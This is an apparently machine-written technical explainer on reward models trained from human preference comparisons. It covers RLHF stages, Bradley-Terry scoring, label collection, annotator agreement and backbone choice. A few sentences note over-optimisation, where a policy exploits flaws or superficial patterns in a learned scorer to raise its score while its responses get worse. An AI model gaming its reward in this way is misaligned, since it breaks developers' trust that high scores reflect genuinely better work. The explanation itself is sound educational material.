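# Reward models that score responses by human preference: how they are built, what multi-objective heads add, and how well they track people

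## What a preference-trained reward model does

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score, which should be higher the better people would like the response. Developers usually make one by training a language model on records of people choosing between two responses to the same prompt. It can then score responses that no person has read. Its best-known use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure used to train assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a score for it, and shifts towards the kinds of output that earned higher scores. In RLHF, the reward model provides the score in place of a human judge.

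### Why people compare responses instead of writing a formula

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every output, but for many tasks nobody can write a formula to calculate it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The formula would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that earns a high reward but isn't what anyone wanted. Text is also hard to score by formula. ROUGE, the usual formula for grading summaries, counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) calls ROUGE a rough proxy for quality and reports that human judges preferred summaries from a model trained against a reward model to those from one trained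 against ROUGE.

Reinforcement learning systems can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so having people score every output would be far too expensive. Christiano and colleagues therefore collected a modest number of human judgements, fitted a model to them, and used the model to score everything else. They asked for comparisons rather than absolute marks because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning. The method also suits tasks where a person can recognise good work but couldn't produce it.

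### The stages of RLHF

Most later work follows the version from OpenAI's InstructGPT project (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The project began with GPT-3, a model trained only to predict the next piece of text.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
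2. **Preference collection.** For each of some 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked several responses from best to worst. Any two responses in a ranking make a preference pair, one chosen and one rejected.
3. **Reward model training.** The team took a fine-tuned model, removed the final layer that predicts text, and trained it to output a single score instead, with the chosen response of each pair scoring above the rejected one.
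4. **Policy optimisation.** The language model in training, now called the policy, wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored each response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy towards higher scores.

The last three stages can repeat, with labellers comparing responses from the newest policy. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons, however, came from the supervised models, and some came from policies trained with PPO.

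Stage four has a brake on it. Stiennon and colleagues trained their policy on this quantity, and not on the bare score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to that response, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the supervised model gave to it before reinforcement learning began. β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response twenty times as likely, the log ratio is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3, so with β at, say, 0.1, the response loses 0.3 from its score. The average log ratio over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, so the subtraction is called the KL penalty.

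Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one way of answering, and it keeps responses close to the kind the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters because a reward model only approximates human preference. Beyond some point, a policy can score higher while its responses get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

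### What a score means

To get from choices to numbers, a reward model needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 as a method for analysing paired comparisons. If response A has score s(A) and response B has score s(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))]

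If two responses score 1.2 and 0.2, the model predicts that a labeller will pick the first 73% of the time. This is the exponential of the first score, 3.32, divided by the sum of both exponentials, 3.32 and 1.22. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one option is much better, while the formula makes the outcome almost certain if the gap is large enough.

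The right-hand form of the equation contains only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both, to get 11.2 and 10.2, still gives 0.73. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The zero point is therefore a convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores before reinforcement learning so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with the reference summaries in their dataset.

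For language models, the zero point can also differ from prompt to prompt. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so the training data never compare responses to different prompts. Adding 5 to every score on a recipe prompt and subtracting 2 from every score on a tax prompt would leave the model's fit to the labels unchanged. Training therefore doesn't make a score of 3 on the recipe prompt comparable to a score of 3 on the tax prompt. Re-centring the average doesn't fix this, because it shifts the scores on all prompts by the same amount. The offsets between prompts are unlikely to be very large, since a single network scores every prompt, but the labels don't constrain them. Score differences within a prompt are comparable across prompts. On either prompt, a difference of 1 means a predicted probability of 0.73 that people prefer the higher-scoring response.

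### What developers use the score for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Because all the responses answer the same prompt, an offset that the prompt adds equally to every score doesn't affect which one is chosen.

Reinforcement learning is nearly as safe in this respect. An offset adds the same amount to the reward of every response to a given prompt, so it can't change which policy is best. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls group relative policy optimization (GRPO) a turning point for training models to reason. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, which cancels the offset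 entirely.

Filtering responses for training data needs more care, because discarding everything below a fixed score compares scores across prompts. This may favour prompts with a high offset over prompts with good responses. Keeping the best few responses to each prompt avoids the problem.

A reward model can also label new preference pairs. It scores two new responses and labels the higher-scoring one "chosen", without a person reading either. These pairs can train another reward model, or a policy through direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy from the pairs themselves and needs no separate reward model during training. Ouyang and colleagues also used reward model scores to decide which version of their supervised model to keep. *A Comprehensive Survey on Learning from Rewards for Large Language Models* (Wu, 2025) covers methods that use reward signals to steer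 a response while the model is writing it, or to correct it afterwards.

### Pairwise accuracy and RewardBench

The standard check on a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. The size of the gap between the scores doesn't matter, so a barely higher score counts the same as a much higher one.

People disagree about which responses they prefer, so a reward model should not be expected to predict their choices 100% of the time. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models matched the choices of labellers in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. On that data, the reward model predicted a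 labeller's choice about as well as a second labeller would have. The result describes one particular set of contractors, and Ouyang and colleagues did not claim more than that.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first public benchmark for reward models. It reports pairwise accuracy in four categories (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning), built largely from pairs where one response is better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug in the other response's code. A fifth category, Prior Sets, gathers test data from older human-preference collections, including those of Anthropic and of Stiennon and colleagues. It counts for half as much in the overall score because its labels are noisier and its tasks less clearly defined. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor, on which models score about 20 points lower on average.

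### From simulated robots to assistants

The method started with Atari games and simulated robots. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed contractors pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. Feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions was enough to solve most of the tasks, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of a person's time. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 human comparisons. Judges preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only to imitate people. Some of the gain came from longer summaries, which accounted for about a third of the gap in a comparison at 6.7 billion parameters. In 2022 InstructGPT extended the method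 to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's interface, and labellers preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

### Learned scores beside rewards that a program can check

InstructGPT used learned preference scores for every kind of prompt, including requests for stories and factual questions. In 2025 and 2026, developers often have a program give the reward when it can check an answer against a known solution or by running tests on code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's text on reinforcement learning, points out that a program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, while a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that a policy can exploit. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that rewards from rules or verifiers are now the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning. Developers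 still use learned scores for open-ended helpfulness, which a program mostly cannot check.

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, shows the division inside one training run. For mathematics, science, code and problems that call for external tools, it describes rewards with only two values, for success or failure. Some of these rewards come from "judge models" rather than programs, so "checkable" in practice includes answers that a second language model marks as right or wrong. The team also dropped the KL penalty in this stage to speed up learning. This choice also makes sense because one purpose of the penalty is to keep a policy near the kinds of responses a learned scorer was trained on, and an exact check isn't limited to those responses.

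A later stage of the same run covers writing, translation, role-play, question answering and general conversation, and mixes three sources of reward. The first is written rules, which are precise but cover only what a rule can express. The second is "outcome reward models". Papers use that term in several ways, but here it evidently means learned models that score a finished response directly. They give steady scores and make training efficient, but a policy can more easily exploit them through superficial patterns. The third is generative reward models, which are language models that judge by writing text. They are harder to exploit, but their judgements vary more. Z.ai combines the three so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. These assessments are the developer's own, and that part of the report doesn't quantify them.

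*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), on another openly released model, divides tasks among reward sources in much the same way. Programs check logic, code and instruction following, and a verifier model grades science and mathematics. Language-model judges score search tasks by matching entities and written research reports by applying a rubric. For tasks whose answers cannot be verified, such as open-ended chat, a generative reward model compares the policy's response with a fixed reference response and returns its confidence that the policy's response would win. That model learns from preference pairs with a training loss close to the one for ordinary scorers, so this newer kind of judge still relies on the Bradley-Terry idea. Because the reference is fixed, its scores, unlike plain scores, can be read as the chance of beating a known answer to that prompt, although a weak reference will still inflate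 them.

DeepSeek-V4 also uses a generative reward model for tasks that are hard to verify, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). The survey also reports that developers often document such practices only partly, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much of a current model's training still depends on human preference labels.

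## Collecting the preference labels

A reward model can learn only what its training labels record. Before training one, developers must decide who will compare the responses, what these labellers will write down, and which models will produce the responses.

### Who labels

Anthropic paid crowd workers to build its helpful-harmless data, an early collection that Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Most of the data came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers chatted with a model about anything they liked and, at each turn, picked one of two responses. Roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data by the time Anthropic vetted them. It spot-checked their writing, on the guess that people who write well also judge well. The workers decided for themselves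 what "helpful" meant. Anthropic didn't expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, using a screening test to find people who noticed harmful outputs and were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. NVIDIA relied more on specialists for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which had a pool of more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Science questions went to people with a relevant degree, code to people who had worked as software engineers, and tasks in languages other than English to fluent speakers. Annotators could search the internet but not use a language model.

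Users of a product can also supply labels. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, a set of slides on preference data, shows ChatGPT offering two answers side by side and a research demo with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users judge answers they wanted, whereas paid workers follow instructions. Lambert lists as an open question whether labels from the workplace carry over to end users.

Language models are the cheapest way to label responses. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade 255,864 responses, far more than they could have paid people to read. Wang and colleagues object that such labels can be no better than GPT-4's judgement, which matched 86.0% of the labels in RewardBench. GPT-4 also tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to resemble it. In addition, OpenAI's terms can limit commercial use of the data.

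Some tasks need no judge, such as mathematics problems, where a correct solution is preferred to an incorrect one. For instructions that a program can check, Lambert describes generating one response with the instruction ("respond in all lowercase") and one without it, then labelling the first as chosen. For other tasks, good human labels are expensive. Lambert estimates that a typical contract costs about $500,000, and says the buyer throws out much of the first batches while the two sides work out what they want.

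### What the labeller records

The simplest label is a choice between two responses. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Anthropic's used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so workers had to pick a side, while the public comparison site Chatbot Arena lets visitors declare a tie. NVIDIA's annotators chose "slightly better", "better" or "much better" in either direction, or said that neither response was valid. They also gave a reason in a sentence or two.

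A labeller can instead rate each response, either overall or on separate attributes. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave every response a mark from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Unlike a comparison, ratings can show whether both responses were good or both were bad. But Stanford's textbook on learning from human preferences warns of calibration problems, because one person's 4 may be another's 3. To hold GPT-4 to a fixed standard, UltraFeedback described what each mark meant, showed it all four responses to a prompt at once, and required a written rationale.

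The wording of the question matters as much as the scale. Anthropic's workers chose the more helpful response in ordinary conversations, but the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Each conversation continued from the chosen response, so the provoked ones grew steadily more harmful. Bai and colleagues think this gave the model many examples of bad behaviour and too few good replies to hostile users, and they recommend asking for the better response in both cases.

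### Whose responses the labeller compares

A developer training its own policy has good reason to collect labels on that policy's responses, which researchers call on-policy data. As the policy improves, its responses become less like the ones people have already compared. The Manning edition of Lambert's textbook names the need for on-policy data as one of the two main challenges in preference collection, the other being cost and operational complexity.

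Anthropic collected its data in three rounds for this reason. The first round used a language model that had not been trained with RLHF. In the second, workers compared responses that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, usually 16. In the third, they compared responses from RLHF-trained policies, which Anthropic updated roughly every week for five weeks. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate when both responses scored highly. Two such responses are harder to tell apart, and the earlier rounds contained few of these pairs.

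A public dataset can't follow every developer's policy, so its builders aim for variety. For each prompt, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which included large and small versions of the same model family so that a family's writing style wouldn't indicate the quality of the answer. NVIDIA also used 17 models and took each pair of responses from two different ones. NVIDIA's models were popular in August 2024, and a scorer trained on their output may be less reliable on responses from much newer systems.

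### The main datasets compared

| Dataset | Size | Labeller | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful-harmless (2022) | About 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons | Crowd workers | Choice, with strength recorded but mostly unused |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | 63,967 prompts, 255,864 responses, 340,025 pairs | GPT-4 | Ratings from 1 to 5 on four attributes, plus written critiques |
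| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | 9,125 pairs | People, 3 to 5 per pair | Strength of preference, added to the human ratings in HelpSteer2 |
| Skywork's 80K set (2024) | About 80,000 pairs | People and language models | Chosen and rejected |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 pairs | People, including specialists, 3 to 5 per pair | Strength of preference, with reasons |
| SynPref-40M, behind Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) | 40 million pairs, 26 million after curation | People for a small part, then language models and reward models | Chosen and rejected |

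Raw pair counts can be misleading. Four responses to one prompt make six pairs, so UltraFeedback's 340,025 pairs cover fewer than 64,000 prompts. In HelpSteer3-Preference, by contrast, at least three people judged each pair. Skywork's 80K set is drawn from existing collections, including HelpSteer2, so combining it with HelpSteer2 counts some material twice.

### What turning ratings into pairs throws away

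Most developers reduce whatever the labeller recorded to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, say that this makes the data easy to optimise. It also discards much of what the labeller recorded. A pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3, although the first pair contrasts a terrible answer with an excellent one and the second contrasts two mediocre ones. A pair rated 4 and 5 also gets that label, so the scorer never learns that both responses were good. Two responses with equal ratings produce no training pair.

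When a preference label comes from averaging attribute ratings, it also leaves out the reasons for the choice. Suppose response A gets 5 for instruction-following, 2 for truthfulness, 3 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness, while response B gets 3, 5, 4 and 2. A averages 3.75 and B averages 3.5, so A becomes the chosen response, and the pair doesn't show that B was rated much higher for truthfulness. Some reward models are trained directly on the attribute ratings to avoid this loss.

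Developers have tried to keep the strength of preference. Meta's Llama 2 subtracted a margin from the score difference during training, so that a strongly preferred response had to outscore the other by more. Lambert reports in *Reward Modeling* that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. One explanation is that enough plain choices reveal strength indirectly, because people pick a much better response more consistently than a slightly better one. Bai and colleagues trained on plain choices, and on helpfulness data the gap between two scores still predicted how often workers preferred the higher-scoring response.

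Strength labels also depend on annotators' habits. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the general, science and code annotators, all from the contractor Scale AI, mostly chose "better" rather than "slightly better". The multilingual annotators, from a different contractor, mostly chose labels near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained their staff differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. If training explains the difference, a margin based on these labels would train the scorer on differences between contractors rather than between responses.

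### How Skywork AI curated 40 million pairs

Public collections contain tens of millions of pairs, but most have labels from language models that nobody has checked. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and looked for a way to apply a small amount of careful human work to all of them. They removed duplicates and any pair whose prompt shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a test prompt, then processed the rest in two stages.

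In stage one, which covered about a million pairs, the team repeated these steps eight times:

1. **Describe each pair.** Language models recorded the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what qualities the user wanted, and a guideline for judging that particular pair.
2. **Label a small set by hand.** Annotators used the descriptions to verify the "gold" pairs. They could consult search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. The process started from Skywork's 80K set.
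3. **Train and test a reward model.** It learned from "silver" pairs, which language models had labelled, and the team tested it on the gold pairs.
4. **Look for more pairs like its mistakes.** For every gold pair that the reward model got wrong, the team retrieved eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. For a correct prediction the number fell with confidence, to four at a predicted probability of 0.6 and one at 0.9.
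5. **Label the new pairs.** Several language models judged each one after seeing similar pairs with human labels. The team combined repeated votes from each model, then combined the models' verdicts.

Stage two used no further human labels. The team trained a second reward model on the gold pairs alone and used it with the best model from stage one. If the stage-one model's prediction matched a pair's existing label, the pair was not relabelled. Otherwise, language models relabelled it. A further check kept pairs whose original label matched the prediction of the gold reward model and that of the stage-one model, the language models, or both. This left 26 million pairs. For an experimental version, the team also reversed the labels of discarded pairs and trained on those.

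The human work was small by comparison. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total, at $0.10 to $0.70 each. Their work seems to have made most of the difference. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set didn't improve the model. In a test of a single round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. When people checked samples from stage two, they agreed with 86% of the labels it had kept and 92% of those it had reversed.

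Annotators' labels were more useful when they had more help. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had the written descriptions, and 3.2 when they could use search engines and language models as well. This suggests that much of the benefit came from checking facts and code, which is consistent with about 75% of the pairs having an objectively better answer. The team prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded those that an annotator couldn't decide. This made the labels cleaner but less informative about matters of taste.

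### How often annotators agree

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. In the earlier summarisation project, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers only about 63% of the time, on about 320 examples that Bai and colleagues suspected were unusually hard.

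Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference. This is a weighted Cohen's kappa, not a percentage, so it corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Some of the agreement results from filtering the data before calculating kappa. For each pair, the team kept the three judgements closest to one another, and they removed the pair if even those three were more than two steps apart.

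Liu and colleagues compared several labelling methods against their own gold labels. People working without language models matched the gold labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Language models guided by similar human-labelled examples matched 93% and 84%. However, the gold labels came from annotators who could use language models, which gives an advantage to methods that also use them, so the higher scores don't show that the guided models predict people's preferences better than people do.

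Agreement between annotators limits how accurate a reward model can be. Suppose that on every pair each annotator independently picks the majority's favourite with probability p. Two annotators agree if both pick it or both miss it, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.73 and solving for p gives

p = [1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)] / 2 ≈ 0.84

A perfect scorer would always give the majority's favourite the higher score, so it would match a single annotator 84% of the time. No scorer given only the prompt and the responses could do better. Because the summarisation figure has a 4-point uncertainty, this ceiling could be anywhere between 81% and 87%. The ceiling is higher if the test labels combine several people's votes. A perfect scorer would match the majority of three such annotators about 93% of the time.

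The calculation unrealistically assumes that every pair is equally hard. If everyone agreed on 46% of pairs and chose at random on the other 54%, two annotators would still agree 73% of the time, on all of the easy pairs and half of the rest. But a perfect scorer would also match an annotator only 73% of the time, because nobody can predict a random choice. Any mixture of easy and hard pairs that produces 73% agreement puts the limit between 73% and the 84% calculated for equally hard pairs. InstructGPT's reward models, at 72.4%, may have been 11 points short of the limit or almost at it. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which, and finding out would take many judgements of the same pairs.

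Annotators also don't make mistakes independently. If most of them like a response because it contains an impressive link, and the link doesn't work, they will agree and be wrong. Shared mistakes like this raise the agreement rate and the calculated ceiling without making the labels any better. The ceiling describes how well a scorer can predict labels, not how well it can recognise good responses.

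### When disagreement isn't noise

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the disagreements in human-labelled datasets into ten categories and found that most came from causes such as underspecified tasks and differences in response style. If someone asks for an explanation of inflation without saying how long it should be, one annotator may want a paragraph and another a full page, and neither is mistaken. Treating such disagreement as noise implies that there is a right answer which one of them missed.

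A standard reward model doesn't distinguish a weak preference that everyone shares from a strong disagreement between groups. Suppose 60% of labels favour a short answer and 40% a long one. Every annotator might be nearly indifferent and pick the short answer six times out of ten, or 60% of people might always want the short answer and 40% always want the long one. With one label per person, the data look the same in both cases, and the Bradley-Terry model fits the same score gap of about 0.4. A policy trained hard against that score will learn to give short answers to everyone. This does little harm if people are nearly indifferent, but if they fall into two groups, 40% of users will get the answer they like less every time.

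With three or more responses, a single score for each may not be able to represent the group's preferences. For example, three equal groups might rank responses A, B and C in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, though the true split is two to one. Liu and colleagues say that such cycles typically arise from near ties, subjective tasks, and annotator groups with conflicting preferences.

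Common ways of cleaning data make this harder to see. NVIDIA's filter removes the judgements furthest from the rest, which may be careless or may reflect a minority view. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed guidelines may not fully capture minority preferences. They wanted consistent labels because, in early experiments that they describe as under-studied, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to pick up irrelevant cues such as text formatting. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), however, reports that in a case study of summarisation, reward models trained on pairs with a range of agreement levels led to better results downstream, which contradicts the view that higher agreement is always better.

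Recording more about each label would help separate the two kinds of disagreement. If a dataset keeps every annotator's vote with an anonymous identifier, researchers can check whether the same people consistently agree with each other. Recording the criterion could also help, because "which is better for a reader in a hurry?" has a clearer answer than "which is better?" Liu and colleagues found in early experiments that specifying the preference this way improved language models' labels and helped avoid conflicting pairs. They also suggest training reward models for particular people or contexts, so that the same response could have different scores for different users.

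## Building the standard scorer

InstructGPT's reward model was a language model with a new last layer that outputs a score, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes this as the standard architecture.

### From text to a single number

The language model that the developer starts from is called the backbone. The finished scorer works in four steps.

1. **Join the prompt and the response.** The code writes them out as one conversation, with the markers that the backbone uses for the start and end of each turn, and splits the text into tokens (words and word fragments).
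2. **Run the backbone.** For every token it computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the token in the light of the text before it. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 the list has 4,096 numbers.
3. **Take the hidden state at the last real token.** These models read from left to right, so only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole text. "Real" excludes padding, the filler that lets texts of different lengths share a batch. Encoder models, which read in both directions, use a special classification token instead.
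4. **Apply the head.** A linear layer multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. The total is the score.

The head in this example has about 4,000 weights and the backbone has 8 billion, so the backbone does nearly all the computation. If the last hidden state contains no information about a mistake in the response, the head can't detect the mistake, whatever its weights. Developers therefore usually train the backbone along with the head.

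### The pairwise loss and its gradient

Training searches for scores that make the labellers' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. For each pair it minimises

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where r is a score, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, and the logarithm is natural. Lambert also gives the loss as log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which is the same quantity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

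If two responses score 1.2 and 0.2, the margin of 1 gives the first a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeller picked the first response, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeller picked the second.

The gradient determines how far each pair moves the model. Differentiating the loss gives

∇L = −σ(r_rejected − r_chosen) · (∇r_chosen − ∇r_rejected)

Each training step moves against the gradient, raising the chosen response's score and lowering the rejected one's. The factor in front of the gradient is the probability the model assigned to the rejected response, so the update shrinks as the chosen score's margin over the rejected score grows.

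| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Size of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

Mislabelled pairs have a large effect for the same reason. If the model correctly scores one response 3 points above the other but the labeller chose the wrong one by mistake, the gradient from that pair is about twenty times as large as it would be with the right label.

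When many people judge the same pair, the updates from their conflicting labels balance at some margin. If 73% prefer response A and 27% prefer response B, that margin is 1, where each label for A produces an update of size 0.27 and each label for B produces an opposing update of size 0.73. Most pairs have only one label, though, so they produce no opposing updates. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero, so a large network can keep lowering it by memorising individual pairs.

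### Which backbone to start from

Developers disagree about whether to build a reward model from a pretrained model, which only predicts text, or from one that has also been through post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta started its reward models from chat models so that the scorer would have the same knowledge as the policy. A scorer with less knowledge might reward invented facts because it can't recognise them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta built its reward model on the pretrained checkpoint instead.

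Malik and colleagues tested this choice and several others while developing RewardBench 2. They trained 120 reward models with the standard loss, varying the backbone, the training data, the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the number of epochs (passes through the data). In most of the benchmark's domains, a scorer must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

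Reward models built on post-trained models scored higher than those built on base models in both model families compared. With the same training data, a reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model averaged 64.9, and one built on Meta's Instruct version averaged 72.8. For Qwen 2.5 at 7 billion parameters, the averages were 68.2 and 73.3. Reward models built on three versions of Tulu 3, the Allen Institute for AI's post-trained variant of Llama 3.1, averaged 68.2 to 68.7, between the two Llama scores. The starting model's strengths and weaknesses also carried over to the reward model. Tulu's later post-training stages gave reward models that were better in most domains but worse on safety.

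Size made less difference: going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the average from 72.8 to 76.1 for Llama Instruct and from 68.2 to 72.2 for Tulu. The team tried fewer settings at 70 billion, so these gains may be underestimates. Meta also found that larger reward models were more accurate for a similar amount of data, and accuracy was still rising after more than a million comparisons. But a scorer must score every response the policy writes during reinforcement learning, so a larger one increases the compute needed for the whole run.

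These averages come from the best run for each combination of backbone and data, chosen by its score on the benchmark itself. This favours combinations with more runs. Small gaps between averages mean little, since two runs with the same listed settings scored 60.0 and 59.1.

A backbone with a high average score also may not suit every use. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model works best in reinforcement learning when it shares its lineage with the policy.

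### Which data helps which skill

The team used two collections of preference pairs. The Tulu mix has about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork mix is Skywork's 80K set. The table shows each mix's results averaged over the five post-trained backbones of 7 or 8 billion parameters, three of which are versions of Tulu.

| Domain | Tulu mix | Skywork mix | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 72.8 | 61.9 | 74.8 |
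| Precise instruction following | 36.1 | 37.1 | 41.3 |
| Mathematics | 63.2 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| Safety | 81.9 | 88.7 | 86.3 |
| Focus (answering the question asked) | 73.7 | 89.0 | 86.3 |
| Ties (several equally good answers) | 57.6 | 59.9 | 70.3 |
| Average | 64.2 | 66.6 | 70.3 |

Reward models trained on the Tulu mix scored 11 points higher on factuality, while those trained on Skywork's pairs scored 15 points higher on focus and 7 points higher on safety. Training on both gave the best average for every backbone, although focus and safety scores were slightly lower than with Skywork's pairs alone. Some of the benefit may come from having more data, since using only part of either collection made the reward models worse.

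In mathematics, the scorer's results depended heavily on the backbone and, on average, hardly at all on the choice of data. With both data mixes, the scorer built on Qwen got 71.6% and the one built on Llama 8B Instruct got 61.7%. Qwen's Instruct models are themselves strong at mathematics, and the untuned Qwen base model already led the Llama one by 7 points. This makes sense because the backbone has to detect a slip in the algebra to rank a correct solution above the flawed one. Training on preference labels teaches it very little algebra, because each label records only which solution was better.

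The Qwen scorer even beat the 70-billion-parameter models, the best of which got 69.9%. The gap is only about three of the mathematics domain's 183 prompts, so the comparison is weak. Training data did matter for the Qwen scorer, which fell to 64.5% when trained on the Tulu mix alone.

### One epoch or two

Developers usually train reward models for a single epoch. Meta did so for Llama 2 after finding that longer training could lead to overfitting, where a model learns its training examples in too much detail and gets worse on new ones.

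Malik and colleagues found that a second epoch can help. Of their eighteen best models, one for each combination of backbone and data, eight had trained for two epochs. The benefit seems to depend on the learning rate. With a Tulu backbone and the Tulu mix, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ gave average scores of 60.0, 63.5 and 61.9 after one, two and three epochs. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, about seven times higher, the scores were 55.6, 52.9 and 49.8. This may be because a model trained with small steps still has something to learn in the second epoch, while one trained with large steps has already begun to overfit in the first. In two other configurations the second epoch added only 1.1 and 0.3 points, which may be noise, since two runs with the same settings can differ by about a point.

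A third epoch didn't give the best average in any tested configuration. A developer who can do only one training run loses little by stopping after one epoch. One who can compare several runs should vary the learning rate along with the number of epochs.

### Margin terms

With the margin m that Meta used in Llama 2 to reflect the strength of a preference, the loss becomes

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

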